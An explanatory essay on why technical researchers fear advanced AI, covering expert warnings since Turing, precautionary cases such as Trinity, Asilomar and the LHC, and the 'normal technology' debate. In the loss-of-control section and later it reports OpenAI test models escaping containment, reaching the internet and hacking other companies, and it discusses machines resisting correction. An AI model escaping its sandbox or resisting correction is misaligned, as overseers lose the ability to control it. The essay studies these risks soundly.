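# Why technical researchers worry about advanced AI, and how their reasons compare with those of other critics

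## Who the worried researchers are and what they are worried about

Many of the scientists and engineers who built the field of artificial intelligence (AI) now believe that more advanced AI could do great or irreversible harm, and some think it could cause human extinction. Mathematicians voiced this worry within a few years of the first electronic computers. Governments took it up in 2023, when the heads of three leading AI companies publicly endorsed it and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

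This is an odd position for people who build technology for a living. People in their profession have often had little patience with those who fear it. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that promotes new technology, announced the winner of its Luddite Award, a mock prize for the year's worst anti-technology idea. The award went to the scientists and public figures who had warned of an AI apocalypse, who received 27 percent of a public vote among ten candidates (ITIF 2016). The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but conceded that neither was personally a Luddite and called both "pioneers of science and technology".

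Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, likewise compared Musk and Hawking to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thought the accusation was misdirected. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, likened it to calling nuclear engineers Luddites when they point out that someone has to control the fission reaction. He added that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, all founders of AI or neighbouring fields, had raised concerns too, and that nobody could call them unqualified. The concerns therefore cannot be put down to ignorance, but they could still be wrong, since experts can misjudge the future of their own subject.

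### Whose reasons these are

A technical researcher is someone trained in engineering, computer science, mathematics or physics who has done research, inside or outside an AI company. The definition includes Hawking, who worked on quantum gravity and never built an AI system, as well as the people who train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers. It excludes executives and investors who have never done research.

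Some of the worried researchers are leading figures in the field. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists; people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning; and David Silver and Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and on OpenAI's GPT models. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but no leader of Meta did. An organiser's list of eminent names does not show what share of the field agrees.

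The chief executives who signed sell the technology they warn about. The Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) noted that some critics have dismissed such warnings as hype meant to stir up excitement. A person's stated reason for a view, meaning the argument they give for it in public, may differ from their motive for holding or voicing it. Whether the argument is sound does not depend on that motive.

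Besides technical researchers, AI has religious, humanist and lay critics. Religious critics argue from the teaching or practice of a faith. Humanist critics argue from an account of what human beings are and what makes their lives worthwhile, one that does not depend on revelation. Lay critics are members of the public without professional training in the subject, who express their views in opinion polls, public meetings and protests. These labels are better for classifying reasons than for classifying people, because one person can belong to several groups. A programmer may be a devout Catholic, for example, and Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a largely humanist case against handing certain human decisions to computers.

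### How developers make an AI system

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it goes wrong they can look for the faulty line. Developers make modern AI systems differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the work in stages.

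The core of an advanced AI system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model, for instance, receives a stretch of text and guesses what comes next. An algorithm compares the guess with the real continuation and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this step for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which contains a broad range of information but is not tailored to any particular task.

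Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as radiological images or exemplary answers to questions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, which are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores can come from people who say which answers they prefer or, in mathematics and programming, from a computer that checks whether the answer is right. Many recent models are also trained to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Finally, developers connect the model to a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, the web, and software that lets it plan and act.

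Developers thus choose the data, the layout of the network and what earns a high score, but they do not write the rules by which the finished model answers. If a company wants its model to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, it has no line of code inside the network to change. Instead, it rewards refusals until they become the usual response, adds a filter in case that fails, and tests the result.

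### Four terms

An AI agent is a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt during multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and affect its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, take actions on websites or hand part of the work to other agents. For example, an agent may send an email that a chatbot would only draft, and then deal with the reply.

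Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. The Singapore glossary adds that current work tends to emphasise behaviour, which developers can observe in tests, whereas they have to infer a system's aims. The intentions need not be good, so a system that faithfully helps a fraudster counts as aligned with the fraudster.

Superintelligence is an AI system that, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words, "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, 2025). Writers differ on how capable such a system must be. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good compared his "ultraintelligent machine" with any single person, however clever. In CBS News's *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the physicist Max Tegmark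 gave as a clear case a cluster of AIs smarter than all eight billion people together. Someone who expects Good's machine soon may well doubt that Tegmark's cluster is close. All these versions require ability across many domains, so AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, does not qualify. None requires consciousness, a body or malice, and no system yet meets any of them.

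Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. Bengio and colleagues limit the term to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition and notes that even the impossible cases need not end in extinction, since humanity might survive in a marginal role. The definition excludes much of what newspapers call "going rogue". In 2026 OpenAI revealed that models under test had broken out of their confined environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The escape was serious, but OpenAI then took steps to pause training while it investigated, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning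 that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. A company that can still do this has not lost control in the strict sense.

### What the systems can do in December 2026

Many older arguments on both sides assume that capable machines are far off, so their dates matter. As late as July 2025, Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December, agents were often finishing tasks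 that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their abilities remain uneven, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that they were nowhere near matching the general capabilities of humans.

Even so, most of the researchers who fear catastrophe do not expect it from the models now on sale. In a post that appears in Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he considers the risk from present models low. He worries instead about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Researchers who share this view treat present-day incidents as evidence about what later systems might do.

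### Public warnings from 1951 to 2026

- 1951: Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, suggested that a machine might think more intelligently than people do and that we should feel "greatly humbled" even if we could switch it off.
- 1960: Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that a machine might pursue a purpose other than the one its makers really wanted.
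- 1965: Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better ones, in an "intelligence explosion".
- 2000: Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, urged researchers to give up some work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.
- 2014: Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek asked in a newspaper whether anyone was taking AI seriously enough.
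- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments".
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and days later Amodei called for slower development.

In 2014, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek brought the argument to a wide public with *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article prompted by a Hollywood film about a machine mind. They cited self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the voice assistant Siri as landmarks. Since everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, they reasoned, more intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They also warned of autonomous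 weapons in the near term, economic upheaval in the medium term and, further off, machines more capable than people. They argued that such machines are possible because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does, and they borrowed from Good the idea that the machines could repeatedly improve their own design. They concluded that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, but that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

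The four complained that humanity was neglecting the problem. They wrote that it was responding to AI more or less as if an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in a few decades and humanity had replied that it would leave the lights on. They found little serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes. The argument from physics shows only that superhuman machines are possible, not when they will arrive or how likely they are, so the case for acting early rests on how much is at stake and how long the preparations might take. The four asked people to work on avoiding the risks but did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Their request was much milder than Joy's in 2000 or the pause letter's in 2023.

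The statement of 30 May 2023 makes an even milder request but names a far worse danger. Its signatories declared, in a single sentence, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction, how likely this is or what anyone should do about it. This brevity made it easier for company heads, their employees and university professors to sign the same text, even if their reasons were quite different.

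### Four families of reason

Technical researchers give four kinds of reasons for worrying about advanced AI, and many hold more than one. The first concerns capability. AI may come to exceed human ability, perhaps quickly, and people might then be unable to control it. The second concerns objectives, because a machine may competently pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The third concerns assurance. Researchers who give this reason argue that nobody can yet provide evidence, before use, that the most advanced systems will stay within stated safety limits. The fourth concerns people. Criminals, governments or companies may do harm with AI that works exactly as intended, and competition may push developers to go faster than they themselves think safe.

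## Why scientists and engineers usually resist precaution, and when they make an exception

All four families of reason lead some researchers to make the precautionary claim that people should restrict an activity because it might do serious harm, even if no one has yet proved that it does. Scientists and engineers usually distrust such claims. But a few times since the 1940s, they have investigated a remote danger before going ahead, and once they stopped work while they investigated. These cases help explain why people with the same training may dismiss one warning and sign another.

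### Two versions of the precautionary principle

Lawyers and regulators know this idea as the precautionary principle. Its weak version appears in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. They still decide which measures are worth their cost, so a scientist can accept this version without accepting any particular ban.

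In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went much further. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if the science of cause and effect is incomplete. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent, not the public. As the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out, the threat no longer has to be serious or irreversible.

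The legal scholar Cass Sunstein became the best-known critic of this strong version. His main objection, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that it gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Golden rice, for example, is a crop genetically engineered to supply vitamin A. The principle forbids its developers to release it until they prove it harmless. But keeping it off the market leaves some children short of vitamin A, which also threatens their health, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they look at one risk at a time. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind without asking how probable they are.

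Sunstein thinks it sensible to spend money on preventing a disaster even when it is unlikely, as governments do against terrorism. But he argues that supporters of a restriction must compare the risks of restricting with the risks of not restricting, not just point to one of them. The comparison may still favour restriction if the loss from restricting would be temporary and the loss from not restricting permanent. Some writers, such as the philosopher Hans Jonas, would give the gloomier forecast extra weight from the start.

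### Why researchers prefer to go ahead

Researchers who oppose restrictions often begin with the benefits people would forgo. Even Bill Joy, who urged his colleagues to give up some research, wrote in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that the Industrial Revolution had immeasurably improved everyone's life, and he expected genetic engineering to bring treatments for most diseases. A ban gives up such gains to avoid a harm that may never come. These researchers also argue that people are bad at predicting what a technology will do, so a ban may well target the wrong one.

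Engineers also trust trial and error, because it has taught them much of what they know about safety. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) lists several mistakes that careful people failed to catch in advance. An Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because of a leftover piece of code. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A bug in a standard Java search routine went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Engineers discovered these faults through use and could then correct them. A regulator who insisted on proof of safety beforehand would have prevented the trials that exposed them. This argument for trial and error assumes that someone survives the failure and can correct its cause.

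### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb would heat the surrounding air until nitrogen nuclei fused. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the next layer of air to the same point, the reaction would spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance. His colleagues redid the calculation and became convinced that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

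Teller and two other physicists at Los Alamos wrote a full analysis in August 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a mass of hot air with the energy that would escape as radiation. Where they did not know a value, they chose a dangerous one, and they assumed nitrogen reacts far more readily than they had reason to believe. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. They nevertheless asked for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out a self-sustaining detonation in the air or the oceans.

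The scientists who judged the danger were thus the ones building the bomb, and they worked in secret. Later writers disagree about the odds. Joy gives three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Tegmark and colleagues, gives less than three in 100,000 and calls the story apocryphal. The 1946 analysis compares energies and gives no such probability.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that they might turn a harmless microbe into one that resisted antibiotics, made a toxin or caused cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the letter that a group under the biochemist Paul Berg published in July 1974, asking colleagues to halt two kinds of experiment. One put antibiotic-resistance genes into bacteria that lacked that resistance. The other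 joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They had very few data. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), by Berg, David Baltimore and colleagues, gave this ignorance as the reason for caution. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. The statement sets out four levels of containment, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to airlocks, showers and filtered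 exhaust air. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants put off the most dangerous experiments, including those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The protections were to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in. The US National Institutes of Health soon issued guidelines.

The fears about recombinant DNA proved unfounded. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The precautions were arguably unnecessary, but they did little to hold back research, because the moratorium lasted only months and the rules allowed for their own relaxation. Berg doubted that the same method would work in later disputes. At Asilomar, the scientists doing the work had raised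 the alarm themselves, and they reached agreement before commercial interests and entrenched opponents could make it more difficult. Many AI researchers have also raised the alarm about their own work, but large companies already depend on it.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes particles together at very high energies. Physics World reported that Walter Wagner, who had trained as a nuclear physicist, and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop it before it started up in 2008. They feared it might create microscopic black holes or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves.

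CERN had already commissioned a safety study, which found no danger in 2003, and a second group of scientists updated it in 2008. According to CERN (2008), a committee of 20 external scientists unanimously endorsed the updated report's conclusions after five of them had examined it in detail. The committee advised the CERN Council, which represented 20 European governments. The main evidence was that cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. CERN's chief scientific officer estimated that these collisions were equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. The physicists also noted that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are very dense, have survived the same bombardment.

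An outsider might accept all this and still ask how far to trust the argument. Ord and colleagues, who used the collider as a test case, point out that a scientist who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving that probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

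Suppose the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument behind that figure is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. This correction hardly matters when the reported risk is 10 percent, but when it is tiny, most of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. A second, independent argument can reduce that chance.

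*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the LHC review and had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Perhaps one in 10 or one in 100 scientific assessments contains an error, so the upper bound on the risk depends almost entirely on that error rate. But this bound is very loose, because the error rates come from biology and medicine, and the collider could be safe even if the argument for its safety is faulty.

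### Bill Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy asked for much more than a safety review. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, might copy themselves. He also thought small groups would be able to cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without the rare materials that nuclear weapons require. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030. After a career spent trying to make ordinary software reliable, he doubted people would design such machines as well as they hoped.

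He considered defences, such as an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines, but thought them at least as dangerous as the things they would guard against. He saw relinquishment, or deliberately not pursuing certain technologies, as the only realistic choice left. It would require limits on the search for some kinds of knowledge. He cited biological weapons as a precedent, since the United States gave them up unilaterally before a treaty banned them in 1972. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for commercial technologies and would require people to give up some privacy.

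No government took up the proposal. Joy's evidence, mainly forecasts by other technologists and analogies with the nuclear arms race, did not persuade his colleagues. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the writer Paul Duguid replied that Joy had not accounted for how institutions and public pressure shape a technology as it develops.

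Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, rejected relinquishment in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000). He thought it arrogant to suppose that human logic could predict the effects of research. Engineers had built time-shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which had not been the aim. He argued that people can hardly choose in advance which technologies to forgo when they cannot agree even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society. He saw no sign of the technologies that would make machines intelligent. He proposed waiting until there was more than imagination to suggest the dangers were real, and stopping "when danger is imminent".

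Both men forecast badly. Joy thought that nanomachines able to assemble other products were likely within 20 years, but they did not arrive. Dertouzos saw no route to intelligent machines, but AI systems now solve famous problems in mathematics. Dertouzos's general point about poor foresight still holds, but it also weakens the case for his own remedy, because people who predict so badly may not recognise an imminent danger in time to stop.

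### Four conditions for an exception

None of these scientists stated a general rule for accepting precaution, but the cases suggest four conditions. Researchers take a warning more seriously if it describes a mechanism they can calculate or test, and if the harm would be irreversible and could spread without further human action. Finally, there must be no chance to learn from a first failure, since otherwise they would rely on trial and error.

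| Case | Specified mechanism | Irreversible harm | Spreads by itself | No chance to learn from a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly: suspect genes, unknown odds | Possibly | Yes, if the microbe survives outside | Only in the worst cases |
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes, but with hypothetical objects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
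| Joy's three technologies | Only in outline | Yes | Yes | Only in the worst cases |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | Yes, in a strict loss of control | Partly | Disputed |

The physicists went ahead with their experiments because the feared mechanism was precise enough for them to examine and rule out. The biologists could not rule theirs out, so they paused and then worked behind barriers. The biologists gave up little, whereas Joy asked people to abandon whole lines of research. How much a precaution requires researchers to give up therefore seems to matter as well.

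Advanced AI meets some of the conditions better than others. A loss of control in the strict sense is irreversible or nearly so. Software can copy itself, and Democracy Now! reported that in the OpenAI escape of 2026 an agent hacked into several other companies, but a large model can run only where there are many specialised chips. Researchers can describe how a machine with the wrong objective might come to resist correction, but they cannot calculate the outcome as the physicists calculated heat loss. There is also no natural precedent, whereas collisions like the collider's had already happened in nature. Neither people who want a calculation before accepting restrictions nor people who want one before accepting the risk will get it, so the disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof, as it was between Rio and Wingspread.

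Many worried researchers ask for something closer to Asilomar than to relinquishment. Democracy Now! reported that in July 2026 more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies called on the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems.

### When one failure is final

A simple calculation shows why being able to learn from failure matters so much. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new generation of AI has an independent 5 percent chance of failing badly. The chance that ten generations pass without a bad failure is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent.

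If each generation of AI has a 5 percent chance of failing, the risk may be tolerable as long as engineers can repair the damage, and the failures will teach people something. If a single failure is final, however, the chance of catastrophe over ten generations is 40 percent. To bring that down to 5 percent, developers would have to cut the risk in each generation to about half of one percent. This calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but in reality lessons from one generation might make the next one safer, while the next one's greater abilities might make it more dangerous.

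Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes a similar point with a story in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A taxi driver offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing you and your family. No sensible person would accept. But the story is persuasive because waiting does so little harm, and someone dying of a disease that AI might help to cure would have more to lose from delay.

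Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the danger first, as the Los Alamos physicists did. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, he and his colleagues call the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control the "Compton constant". They add that the chance of keeping control falls exponentially if developers run this risk repeatedly. Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90 percent, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

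The comparison with Los Alamos is weaker than the name suggests. The physicists reasoned from well-understood forces between nuclei. Tegmark and his colleagues modelled how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones, and wrote that their formula would yield an estimate of the real risk after researchers evaluated it in more realistic settings. Ord and colleagues' argument implies that a flaw in such a model could matter a great deal. But with a starting figure as high as 90 percent, a flaw would more likely mean that the true risk is lower.

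### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the most developed case against treating AI as an exception. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean unimportant. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, they argue, but firms and public bodies take much longer to turn those methods into products and reorganise their work around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

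This slow spread lets people learn from smaller failures first, a chance that the fear of a final failure leaves out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that before a company lets an AI system make important decisions, the system will have to prove reliable on less important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at that early stage, while it could do little harm. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and doubt that anyone can estimate its probability well enough to guide policy.

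Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to restriction. Resilience means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, for instance by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They object to policies that would confine powerful AI to a few approved developers, because these would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If AI is a normal technology, such policies would make people less safe. This matches Sunstein's argument that there are risks both in taking a precaution and in not taking it.

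The writer Scott Alexander, who helped produce *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people were already adopting AI fast, including in professional work, without waiting for institutions to establish that it was reliable. In a later guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" did not mean predictable, and explained why the two outlooks leave so little middle ground. Even so, in November 2025 they published a joint statement with several of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until much more general systems arrived, that such systems would not be normal if they came soon, and that alignment was still unsolved. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

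Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow change rests largely on the slow pace of adoption, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not by itself refute it. The argument is weakest for AI research itself. A hospital may take years to trust a new system, but an AI company can immediately use its latest model to help design the next one, and the leading companies increasingly do. Dangerous abilities could then develop inside a few companies before the rest of society has had any practice with them. The OpenAI escape gives some support to each side, because the company's test failed to contain the agent but the company could still respond. Resilience depends on people still being able to respond when the systems are much more capable.

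## Machines more capable than their makers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI because each new system will have to prove itself on less important tasks first. Researchers who worry about capability doubt that this will still work once the systems are better than people at nearly everything. Their argument has three premises:

1. Machines can exceed human ability in nearly all domains.
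2. They may do so quickly.
3. A less capable party has no proven way to control a more capable one.

If all three premises are true, people might lose control of AI before they have learned how to keep that control. Whether a machine would oppose its makers is a separate question, which depends on its aims. The argument is weaker without the premise about speed, but it could still hold. If machines overtook people over a century, people could still lose control of them, but would have decades to notice the trend and try remedies.

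### Turing's heresy

Turing sketched the argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He claimed that engineers could build machines that closely imitate the human mind and learn from experience. He expected such machines to surpass people before long, since they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

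Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, recalled in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* that Turing had devoted about one sentence to the matter. Hinton wished he had worried about it sooner, but he had always assumed that superintelligence was a long way off.

In 2023, Hinton changed his mind about whether brains were better than the networks that imitated them. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had believed they were for 49 of his 50 years in the field. Then PaLM, a language model at Google, explained why a joke was funny, and he came to think that digital intelligence might be a better kind. Hawking and his co-authors had argued that no physical law prevents a machine from outperforming a brain. Hinton went further by identifying an advantage that digital machines already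 have.

### How identical copies learn together

Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that the advantage comes from the hardware. Digital computers of the same kind all run a program in exactly the same way. This precision takes a great deal of energy, but it lets developers store a network's weights and run them on another machine, so the network can outlive its hardware. A brain needs only about 30 watts, but its knowledge depends on the peculiarities of its own cells, so nobody can copy one person's connections into another person's head. The knowledge is lost when that person dies unless they have taught it to someone, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

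Identical networks can do without teaching. Suppose n copies start with the same weights, w, and each studies different data. Copy i works out the change Δᵢ that would improve its answers on its own data. All the copies then adopt the weights

w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n.

Each copy has now learned something from data that only the others saw. Hinton describes thousands of copies doing this with thousands of datasets, which he thinks is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He asked Lazarus to imagine a doctor who had seen 100 million patients, including dozens with the same rare condition as yours.

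In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits of information when they average their changes. A sentence contains roughly 100 bits, according to notes on his views at Stellar Moments, so one exchange between copies carries as much information as about ten billion sentences. A teacher who spoke a sentence every three seconds, day and night, would need about 950 years to say that many.

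These figures overstate the advantage. Many of the trillion bits are tiny adjustments that add little, whereas one good sentence can save a pupil months of trial and error. Writing also lets one author teach millions of readers. The copies pool their learning only when developers train them together, and a chatbot does not normally change its weights while it talks to a customer. Still, a thousand copies of a network can merge what they have learned, which a thousand medical students cannot do.

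Hinton's second comparison is weaker. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion, according to Fortune (2023). Yet OpenAI's GPT-4 had "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any single human, so Hinton suggested that it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. But GPT-4 was also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which may be enough to explain the difference. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction as many words, which suggests that the brain learns more from each example.

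By 2026 Hinton thought that language models could become much more intelligent without a lot more data. AlphaGo began by imitating expert players and surpassed them once it generated its own games. A language model could likewise reason from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another, and treat the contradiction as an error to correct. This should work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. In other fields, the model's beliefs may be consistent but still false. Hinton said in a talk that he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*). Within six months of the talk, AI systems had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

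Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, objected that such models are "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings, and are not beings themselves. Lichtenberg thinks that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. But the three premises concern only what machines can do, and a machine that could break into any computer would be just as hard to stop if it felt nothing.

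### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the classic reason for expecting machines to overtake people quickly. Good (1966) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. He predicted that this would "unquestionably" produce an intelligence explosion. The first machine to surpass people in this way would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

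Good still favored building the machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the paper containing his argument, opens by declaring that human survival depends on building it early. In a passage that the writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that someone would probably build it in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the brain or human thought, whereas developers made much of their later progress by training larger networks on more data.

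The word "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine may be able to design a better successor, but the improvement could be small or take a long time, and an explosion requires the gains to come faster each time. If every generation adds half as much as the one before, the gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on never add up to more than 2.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argues that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would keep AI systems from rapidly passing beyond human comprehension and control, as summarised in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). One of his examples, from a 2017 essay, is science. Discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods, so science already improves itself, yet it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists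 has multiplied. Good and Chollet thus disagree about whether better researchers speed up the work by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

### The feedback loop in AI research

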